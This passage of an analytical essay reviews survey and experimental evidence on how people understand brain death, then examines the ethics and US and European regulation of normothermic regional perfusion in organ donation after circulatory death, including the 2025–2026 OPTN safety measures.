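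Ignorance explains only part of this. Among the participants who knew that C.H. was legally dead, 34 per cent would still require the hospital to continue treatment, and 43 per cent wanted doctors to attempt resuscitation if the heart stopped and the family asked for it. After adjustment for other differences, knowing the law lowered support for compulsory treatment by only half a point on a seven-point scale. People's wishes for themselves and their relatives predicted their answers better than knowing the law did, which would make sense if some of them reject the rule. Experts can reject it too. Ludka and colleagues cite a survey that asked American neurologists about a patient whose body a hospital had supported for eight months after brain death. Sixteen per cent said that the patient had not been dead during that time.

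Differences between religious groups also remained after the researchers allowed for quiz scores. On average, the 36 Muslim participants agreed that they would want continued treatment for themselves, while participants with no religion disagreed. This difference is consistent with a principled objection, although 36 people are too few to represent American Muslims. *Japanese Perception of Brain Death and Implications for New Medical Technologies* (2024) notes that earlier surveys conflict on whether religion affects acceptance. Black participants were more likely than white participants to want continued treatment for themselves. The researchers did not ask why, so their results cannot distinguish a different view of death from distrust of hospitals.

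Some support for further treatment was not well thought out. Only 68 per cent of the respondents who would require the hospital to provide it chose a treatment, such as a ventilator, that would keep the heart beating. The others may have wanted the hospital to show the family some respect, without having decided whether C.H. was alive.

### Donors whom people call alive

In the Ohio survey, most people who called a patient alive refused to donate that patient's organs, but about a third of all respondents were willing to donate the organs of at least one patient they had classed as alive. These results only partly support the assumption, sometimes made by supporters of brain death, that the public would refuse to donate if it thought donors were alive.

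For *Abandoning the dead donor rule* (2015), Nair-Collins, Green and Sutin told 1,096 Americans about a patient in an irreversible coma who could not breathe unaided, and stated that removing the organs would cause the patient's death. Seventy-one per cent thought donation should be legal in this case. Among people who were willing to donate after death, 76 per cent would also donate in this situation.

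This considerably supports the view that consent and having no chance of waking can matter more than whether the donor is already dead. However, some participants may not have believed the description. If they thought that a person who will never wake is already dead, they could have dismissed the statement that the operation "causes death" as a technicality.

In *Ethical assessments of brain death and organ procurement policies*, DuBois (1999) surveyed 386 transplant physicians and coordinators and 220 medical and nursing students. Ninety-five per cent supported the dead donor rule, yet more than 60 per cent supported taking organs from patients who had lost only their higher brain functions and were legally alive. According to Skowronski and colleagues, 62 per cent of the respondents also agreed that the loss of the higher brain was death, so many of them were probably following the rule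 while disagreeing with the law about who is dead.

At a Canadian public festival, researchers asked 189 people about a patient whose blood had stopped circulating for five minutes. Sixty-eight per cent thought the patient was dead if there was an order not to attempt resuscitation, and 53 per cent thought so without one. The order makes no difference to the state of the heart at that moment, so some people seem to judge death partly by whether anyone will try to reverse it. However, a small sample of festival visitors is weak evidence about Canadians in general.

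### Feelings about a beating heart

Surveys seldom measure what people feel, but in *Willing to Donate*, Tan, Cruse and colleagues (2026) let participants explain their answers in their own words. They asked 505 people in Britain to imagine that hospital staff had raised the possibility of donating a relative's organs. In one case, the relative was brain dead with a beating heart. In another, the relative's heart had stopped suddenly and doctors had failed to restart it. In the third, the relative was in a coma with some brain activity and would die after doctors withdrew life support.

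Some participants accepted brain death but were troubled that the heart was still beating. One wrote, "I understand that they are actually dead, but it would be difficult." Another found it hard to accept the death of someone who was still breathing, even though a machine was doing the breathing. These people knew the rule and did not dispute it, but they still felt uneasy.

But the heartbeat had little effect on decisions overall. Seventy-three per cent were willing to donate after brain death, the same as after the sudden cardiac arrest. Slightly fewer, 67 per cent, were willing when the relative still had some brain activity. Several participants said this activity made them hesitate, and one said that a person was not dead while the brain had some activity. For these people, brain activity seems to have replaced the heartbeat as the sign that someone is still there. This is evidence of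 a successful rebinding, at least in a country where doctors have declared death by brain criteria for decades.

Tan and colleagues did not report how many participants felt uneasy about the heartbeat, and imagining a decision is easier than making one. People may also be more cautious about those they love. In an online survey of about 1,400 Latvians, respondents tended to accept less restrictive criteria for their own deaths than for the deaths of their closest relatives (Neiders and Dranseika, 2020). If they were relying only on a belief about what death is, they should have chosen the same criteria in both cases.

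### Do people think the dead have minds?

In *More Dead than Dead* (2011), Kurt Gray and colleagues reported that people credit a vegetative patient with less mind than a dead person. Participants read about David, who had been in a car crash, and rated from −3 to 3 how far they agreed with statements such as "David has a personality" or "David can remember the events of his life". David's average score was −0.29 when he was described as dead and −1.73 when he was described as being in a vegetative state. The researchers inferred that people implicitly think of the dead as minds that have left their bodies, but focus on the body when they think of a vegetative patient.

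In *More Dead than Dead*, a later paper with almost the same title, Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd repeated the experiment with 186 Americans and found the same pattern. They then tested whether the wording had caused it. People would agree that Anna Karenina loves her son, even though she dies at the end of the novel. Similarly, participants who agreed that David had a personality might have been describing his whole life. In a second experiment, with 193 people, the researchers therefore added "after his death" or "after his accident" to each statement.

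The dead David's score fell from 0.43 to −1.70. When the story described the vegetative state without saying that David's brain had been destroyed, the vegetative David scored −1.68, practically the same. Only the most religious third of participants still attributed more mind to the dead David than to the vegetative David in the original story, which said his brain had been destroyed. The original finding therefore replicates with its original wording, but it is poor evidence of a hidden belief in souls. *How people perceive the minds of the dead*, a later paper from Gray's laboratory, still cites the finding.

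Psychologists have also claimed that *intuitive dualism*, a tendency to think of minds as separable from bodies, is part of human nature. If so, people might keep believing in something like a soul no matter what scientists told them. In 2004 Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund showed children a puppet play in which an alligator ate a mouse. The children were more willing to say that the dead mouse still loved its mother than that it still needed food.

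H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitive Dualism and Afterlife Beliefs*, looked for the same pattern in six societies with varied religious beliefs. People did think that knowledge and desires were more likely than bodily functions to continue after death. But in every society, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers. Barrett and colleagues concluded that people can easily think of minds as separable from bodies but do not do so by default. This makes it less likely that people who stop believing in the soul are resisting an inborn belief in it.

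### Monks who fear the end of a self they deny

Parfit hoped that giving up the belief in a lasting self would make death less frightening. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this on people whose religion teaches that no such self exists. The study compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans.

The monastics' answers strongly reflected the doctrine that there is no lasting self. When asked to rate from 0 to 100 how similar they would be to their future selves, 60 monastics averaged 6, while Americans averaged 79. All of the monastics answered 0 for five years ahead. Ninety-five per cent said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the prospect of death.

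A questionnaire measured how much nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, feared dying within a year. On questions about the destruction of the self, the monastics averaged 5.74 on a scale from 1 to 7, while every other group averaged between 3.0 and 3.7. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars had said that a good Buddhist should score about 2.2. The paper's abstract describes the result as a greater fear of death, but the monastics' overall fear, which also covered things like their families and punishment in an afterlife, was about the same as that of most other groups.

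Nichols and colleagues also asked people to imagine having a fatal disease and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. They could give it to a stranger instead. Of the monastics, 72 per cent said they would keep it even if the stranger would gain more than five years, compared with 26 to 34 per cent of people in the other groups tested.

The monastics knew and affirmed the doctrine, so their fear is better evidence that a feeling can outlast the belief that supported it than any of the brain-death surveys. Nichols and colleagues suggest that memory sustains the feeling. Someone who remembers a first kiss has a strong sense of having been there, whatever he believes about selves. Buddhist philosophers teach that argument can remove a mistaken theory of the self, but that only prolonged meditation can remove the instinctive sense of one. None of the participants were long-term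 meditators.

Other explanations are possible. The monastics may have recited doctrine when asked about the self and described their real beliefs only when asked about fear. Some might also dread losing the chance to continue their religious training, which would explain why they kept the medicine but fits their answers about the destruction of the self less well. Because the study compared groups at one time, it cannot show that the doctrine made anyone more afraid.

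### Vital power in childhood

Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano looked for something like vital force in children's thinking. In *Young Children's Understanding of the Mind-Body Distinction* (1993), they asked children and adults to choose between explanations of bodily processes. For why people eat every day, the choices were that they want tasty food, that the stomach takes in vital power from the food, or that the stomach and bowels change the food's form before the body absorbs it. Six-year-olds chose the vital-power explanation 54 per cent of the time. Eight-year-olds more often preferred the mechanical explanation, and adults nearly always did.

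Suzanne Morris and colleagues replicated the finding with English-speaking five-year-olds in 2000. The children relied mainly on the idea that the body passes some kind of energy around, and less on the idea that organs have intentions. The researchers suggested that "energy" is a placeholder in the child's theory until the child learns the real mechanism.

If that is right, most people replace the idea of vital force with a better explanation of the same animals as they grow up, with no sign of a crisis. These experiments did not test whether children think an animal matters because it has vital power, so they cannot show what happens to any value attached to the idea. They do show that a vitalist explanation comes naturally even to children who have never heard of vitalism.

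### Old and new pictures side by side

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, has suggested that people patch their old picture of the world instead of replacing it. If so, the old picture should return whenever a situation does not call up the new rule. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill found a trace of this in 2009. Young children often deny that plants are alive, because plants do not seem to move. When asked to decide quickly whether words named living things, even university biology professors took longer to say yes for plants than for animals.

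Context can also determine which idea of death people use. In *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar* (2008), Rita Astuti and Paul Harris told Vezo villagers about a man who had died. In one version, he died in hospital after a doctor gave him injections. In the other, his family had built him a tomb and often dreamed about him. Villagers who heard about the tomb were more likely to say he could still know and remember things. They seem to have held both a biological and a religious idea of death, and used whichever one the story suggested.

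Youngner's clinicians answered as one might expect if they had added a rule about brain death without revising their idea of what death is. Many could apply the rule to the standard case but had no consistent concept to extend to other patients. But confusion would produce the same answers. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after they learned the rule to distinguish the two explanations, but Ludka and colleagues asked for opinions only after the video.

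## Restarting blood flow in organ donors: does the old protection still hold?

How well the dead donor rule protects patients depends on what counts as dead. In a growing number of operations, doctors declare a patient dead because the heart has stopped, and surgeons then restart blood flow to keep the organs healthy. Because this yields better organs, the dispute over it is a good test of whether the revised concept of death still restrains people who want organs.

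### Five minutes without a pulse

These operations are a form of donation after circulatory death, the practice that Miller and Truog questioned. Most of the donors have a devastating brain injury but are not brain dead. *Toward Transparency and Trust* (Buster, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the heart can take up to 90 minutes to stop after doctors withdraw the ventilator, and that some patients do not die in that time. The United States had 943 circulatory-death donors in 2010 (12 per cent of all deceased donors) and 7,283 in 2024 (43 per cent), according to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national organ system (OPTN, 2026).

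Doctors wait for a fixed period before they declare death because a heart sometimes restarts by itself. In 2021 Sonny Dhanani and colleagues published a study of patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support. In recordings from 480 of them, 67 hearts resumed some activity after a pause. The longest pause was four minutes and 20 seconds. A five-minute wait would have been long enough in every case, but hospitals have not always waited that long. In 2008 a team in Denver reported taking hearts from three infants, two of them 75 seconds after the heart had stopped. Italian doctors wait about 20 minutes. On 20 August 2026, the board of the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) set a national minimum of five minutes.

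American law requires the loss of circulation to be irreversible, but even a five-minute wait may show only that it is permanent, meaning that it will not reverse by itself and nobody will try to reverse it. Robert Veatch objected that the Denver hearts could not have stopped irreversibly, because they beat again in other children. Defenders replied that the law concerns the donor's circulation, regardless of whether the heart later works in someone else. They also read "irreversible" as "permanent". The brain soon passes the point at which anyone could revive it, so a permanent loss of circulation becomes irreversible if nobody intervenes.

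This reading comes from ordinary medical practice, not from transplant surgery. When an old man dies in a hospice, a doctor may declare him dead minutes after his last heartbeat, even though a resuscitation team might have brought him back. Nobody is going to remove his organs, so it hardly matters if he died a few minutes later than the certificate says. Permanence also depends on what other people intend. Two patients whose hearts stopped at the same moment may be in the same physical state, yet only the one whom nobody will resuscitate counts as dead. The reading therefore relies on a promise that nobody will restart the circulation.

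### A pump for part of the body

Organs deteriorate quickly in a warm body without blood flow. In *normothermic regional perfusion*, surgeons connect the donor's blood vessels to a pump after doctors declare the donor dead. The pump circulates warm, oxygenated blood through part of the body, usually for an hour or two. In the abdominal version, surgeons first block the aorta, the main artery from the heart, near the diaphragm, so the blood reaches only the abdominal organs. In the thoraco-abdominal version, they instead block the three arteries that branch off the top of the aorta towards the head and arms, and the blood also reaches the heart and lungs.

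The heart can then start beating again. If it works well, surgeons withdraw the pump as soon as they can, according to *Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) use in controlled donation* (Miñambres, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a European consensus conference. The donor's own heart then drives the circulation in the chest and abdomen for a while.

Patients on the waiting list have much to gain from this. Buster and colleagues report that one British hospital performed 48 per cent more heart transplants by using hearts from circulatory-death donors. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 die each day because of the shortage, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026).

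Critics object that surgeons undo the condition on which doctors declared death. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, told NPR that perfusion means "taking organs from people who are no longer dead." The American College of Physicians had called for a pause in 2021 for similar reasons. The objection is strong against anyone who relies on permanence, because the surgeons break the promise not to restart circulation.

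Defenders answer that the loss of circulation counted as death only because it destroys the brain. In 2020 Alex Manara and colleagues, from Britain and Canada, proposed that only the loss of blood flow to the brain must be permanent. On this view, a donor remains dead when the pump sends blood to the liver but none reaches the brain. In the toy example, the donor is now in the same row as the ventilated patient, whose brain has stopped while blood still circulates. Anyone who accepts brain death already considers that patient dead.

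But nobody has examined these donors' brains, as doctors do before declaring brain death. Five minutes after the last heartbeat, the brain might still recover some function if blood reached it. Buster and colleagues cite a study in pigs in which restoring blood flow to the brain after circulatory death brought back brain activity, while clamping the arteries prevented this. If human brains behave the same way, the clamp helps make the loss of function permanent. Buster and colleagues describe the surgeon's new role as "keeping dead" a person already declared dead. Some doctors have proposed adding a brief neurological examination, so that the donor would be dead by both standards.

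It is hard to say whether the clamp harms the donor. The brain would get no blood in ordinary circulatory donation either, so the clamp leaves it no worse off. But running the pump without the clamp might revive the brain, and the surgeon places the clamp to prevent that. The scout in Omelianchuk's example, who gave up mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, only stopped helping, whereas the surgeon is resuscitating most of the body while deliberately keeping blood from the head.

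The defenders' reply also fits poorly with American law. Doctors declare these donors dead under the Uniform Determination of Death Act's first clause, which does not mention the brain.

### When blood reached the brain

The clamps have sometimes failed to keep blood out of the head. In September 2024 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, raised allegations that perfusion had harmed patients. A year later HRSA (2025) ordered OPTN to set up a working group. It also pointed out that a committee planning to collect data on perfusion had concentrated on organ quality and recipients' health. HRSA told OPTN to collect data on donor safety too, including how surgeons blocked the blood supply to the brain.

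The working group first met in October 2025. On 21 November the network sent its members a safety notice, OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025). In it, the network confirmed that it had verified reports of blood returning to the brain, which it called "extremely rare" without giving a number. This can happen if a clamp slips, if the donor has unusual anatomy, or if blood flows through smaller vessels that surgeons have not noticed. The network therefore advised surgeons to cut the blocked arteries on the side nearer the head and leave the ends open, so that any blood reaching the head by another route should drain out instead of building up enough pressure to supply the brain.

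Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to HRSA, gave more detail in a public comment that OPTN posted in December. She wrote that the notice followed a New Jersey case in which the donor's brain received blood for nearly an hour after the operation began. The surgeons were using the abdominal version, which keeps the pumped blood furthest from the head.

By May 2026 the advice was stricter. OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* told surgeons not to give donors drugs that paralyse the muscles, because these could hide an attempt to breathe. If a donor showed signs of life, the surgeons had to return the donor at once to the doctors who had been providing care. This precaution is sensible, but it treats the declaration of death as provisional. Doctors would resume caring for someone they had declared dead, and the best explanation would be that the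 loss of brain function had not been permanent.

The working group struggled to define a sign of life. The minutes of its June meeting, OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026), record a debate about whether movements of the diaphragm show that blood has reached the brain or could be spinal reflexes. The research did not settle this. Members agreed that the team removing the organs should not decide, but should stop and let the hospital's doctors reassess the patient. They also doubted whether people who registered as donors through a driving licence had agreed to an operation that might restore blood flow to the brain.

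On 6 November 2026 OPTN's board approved the first national policy on perfusion, due to take effect on 6 December. According to NPR, the policy requires surgeons to both clamp and cut open the vessels to the brain, and recommends against paralysing drugs. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, called the open vessels a "second safeguard" and said perfusion is safe if surgeons do it properly. Morgan replied that most surgeons already clamped and opened the vessels, so donors would gain little or no protection. She also objected that the board had used an emergency procedure to bring in the first phase before the public could comment. In May OPTN had promised a public comment period before approval.

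Cutting the vessels is physically sound, and requiring it should help donors whose surgeons had relied on a clamp alone. But it addresses only the worry that blood might reach the brain. Ross's objection would apply even if no clamp ever failed, because she thinks restarting the circulation is enough to make the declaration of death untrue. Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, said the board had put "the cart before the horse" by regulating perfusion while the fundamental questions remained open.

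### Europe's experts

European surgeons have used perfusion for longer. In Italy, where doctors wait 20 minutes, it offered a way to rescue organs that had gone without blood during the wait. British officials temporarily paused the thoraco-abdominal version because of concern that blood might reach the brain. Surgeons in Britain and Spain now cut and drain the arteries to the head as well as clamping them. Spanish researchers measured the pressure in arteries at the base of the brain during the procedure, and Miñambres and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence that the brain gets no blood if surgeons take both steps.

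For the consensus conference, 31 experts from nine countries, including the United States, voted on a long list of statements, each of which needed at least 75 per cent agreement to pass. The experts held that nobody should use perfusion if it violates the dead donor rule, and that surgeons must completely prevent blood flow to the brain so that the loss of brain function stays permanent. They rejected every statement that perfusion breaks the rule, including one that restoring circulation to the heart breaks it regardless of how the law defines death.

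This agreement is weak evidence that critics like Ross are wrong. The organisers chose panel members for their experience with perfusion, which, by the report's own account, probably explains their confidence. Seventy-one per cent of the members were transplant surgeons, and only one was an ethicist.

The panel gave different advice on technique depending on whether it was considering the organs or the donor. When voting on the technical success of the thoraco-abdominal procedure, it could not agree that surgeons should cut and drain the arteries to the head. When voting on the brain, it agreed that clamping, cutting and draining those arteries were enough to protect it, but did not consider tying them sufficient by itself. The panel also voted on measures to improve the technical success of the abdominal version, the one involved in Morgan's New Jersey case. There it voted against cutting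 and draining the aorta before starting the pump, a step that American guidance recommends.

### What pigs revealed about "irreversible"

Two experiments at Yale University show why a strict reading of "irreversible" is hard to apply. In 2019 Nenad Sestan's team obtained the brains of 32 pigs from a slaughterhouse. Four hours after death, the researchers began pumping an oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains' blood vessels, and they continued for six hours. Many cells resumed using oxygen and sugar, and the blood vessels responded to drugs. When the team later cut slices from the brains, individual neurons could still fire. The whole brains showed none of the coordinated electrical activity that goes with consciousness. However, the fluid contained a drug that stops neurons from firing normally, so the experiment could not show whether that activity would have returned without the drug.

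In 2022 the same laboratory tried the method on whole bodies. The researchers stopped the hearts of anaesthetised pigs, waited an hour and circulated a similar fluid mixed with the animals' blood. Cells in the heart, liver and kidneys recovered some of their functions, and the hearts showed electrical activity and some contraction. An ordinary heart-lung machine worked much less well. The brains again showed no organised activity, but the fluid again contained drugs to prevent it. Some pigs moved their heads and necks when the team injected a dye for a scan, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

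Both experiments show that cells survive much longer after circulation stops than doctors had assumed, though neither brought an animal back to life or gives any reason to think that a person could wake up hours later. If "irreversible" means that no technique could restore the function, a donor is not dead five minutes after circulation stops, and the time of death will move later as techniques improve. The President's Commission welcomed this flexibility in 1981, when it meant that doctors could save more patients with heart failure, but it is less welcome to surgeons who need an organ soon after the heart stops.

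Permanence avoids the problem, since what a laboratory could do does not matter if nobody is going to do it. But the pig experiments show that this reading depends more on human choices than it seemed to. If the loss is less often physically irreversible within minutes, then it is more often final only because doctors withhold treatment or, in perfusion, place a clamp.

### A single definition in Canada

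A 2023 Canadian guideline, led by the intensive-care physician Sam Shemie, defines all death as the permanent cessation of brain function, marked by the absence of consciousness, brain-stem reflexes and the ability to breathe unaided. The brain may stop working because of an injury or because the heart has stopped supplying it with blood. A missing pulse is therefore evidence about the brain, and doctors must observe the patient for five minutes to be confident that circulation will not resume by itself. Like the American guideline of the same year, the Canadian one lets doctors declare death while the hypothalamus still controls some hormones.

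In Bernat's terms, Canada has one criterion and two ways of testing for it, which is what he and his colleagues had wanted from the President's Commission in 1981. Perfusion becomes easier to defend, because blood flow to the liver has no bearing on whether the brain has stopped for good. The definition is clearer than the American one and makes explicit what it protects. But it will not persuade anyone who thinks a body with circulating blood is alive. Canadian Blood Services, which coordinates organ donation, also helped produce the guideline, so critics can reasonably ask how far the needs of donation shaped it.

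### The attempt to revise the American Act

The Uniform Law Commission, which approved the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1980, appointed a committee to update it. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022), an article in a neurology journal, lists whether "permanent" should replace "irreversible" among the committee's first questions. For brain death, some members wanted to drop the requirement that all functions of the entire brain have stopped. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* quotes the proposed replacement: "permanent coma, permanent cessation of spontaneous respiratory functions, and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes."

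Both changes would have brought the law closer to what doctors already did. A patient whose hypothalamus still worked could have met the new standard for brain death, and a donor whose heart had stopped for five minutes could have met a standard of permanence. But the word "permanent" would not have helped surgeons who use perfusion. If the law required a permanent loss of circulation, without adding "to the brain", restarting the heart would have shown that the loss was not permanent.

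The Commission discussed a draft in Honolulu in July 2023. The US Catholic bishops objected that it would replace whole brain death with "partial brain death", as Angelus News reported. Other critics wanted the law to require doctors to test for every function the Act mentions. The committee's leaders then paused the work and told participants that "no further drafting committee meetings will be scheduled at this time", in a message quoted by Heartland Daily News.

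*The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary published with Clinton's history in late 2025, attributes the failure to the collapse of the integration theory, which left committee members unable to agree on what the law should say instead. The commentary treats the revision as abandoned. The 1980 wording therefore still stands, and in 2026 OPTN's public explanation of circulatory donation still described the loss of function as "irreversible".

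### Has the definition led or followed?

The written definition has mostly followed practice. Surgeons were already taking organs minutes after the heart stopped before doctors agreed that "irreversible" could mean "permanent". They had also been using perfusion in the United States for several years when, in November 2025, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) acknowledged that it had no national standards for the practice. When members of the public asked how a donor's death could remain permanent once circulation had restarted, OPTN ruled the question outside the scope of its policy on circulatory donation. The passage on the "definition of death" in OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community* covers cutting vessels, avoiding paralysing drugs and watching for signs of life, but does not explain why a donor with a beating heart is dead.

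Yet surgeons accept limits even though they lose organs as a result. They wait five minutes while the organs deteriorate, and they must stop if the donor tries to breathe. None of the experts or officials in this dispute has proposed letting blood reach the brain to simplify the operation. Critics and defenders of perfusion both treat a revived brain as a disaster, which they would not do if the dead donor rule had become a mere formality.

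However, the limits now protect something different. Under the older concept, a restarted heart would have shown that the patient was alive, whereas surgeons now regard it as a good result. They stop only if someone might still be there to feel the operation. This protection is real, but it depends on surgeons cutting a few arteries and on staff noticing if the donor takes a breath.
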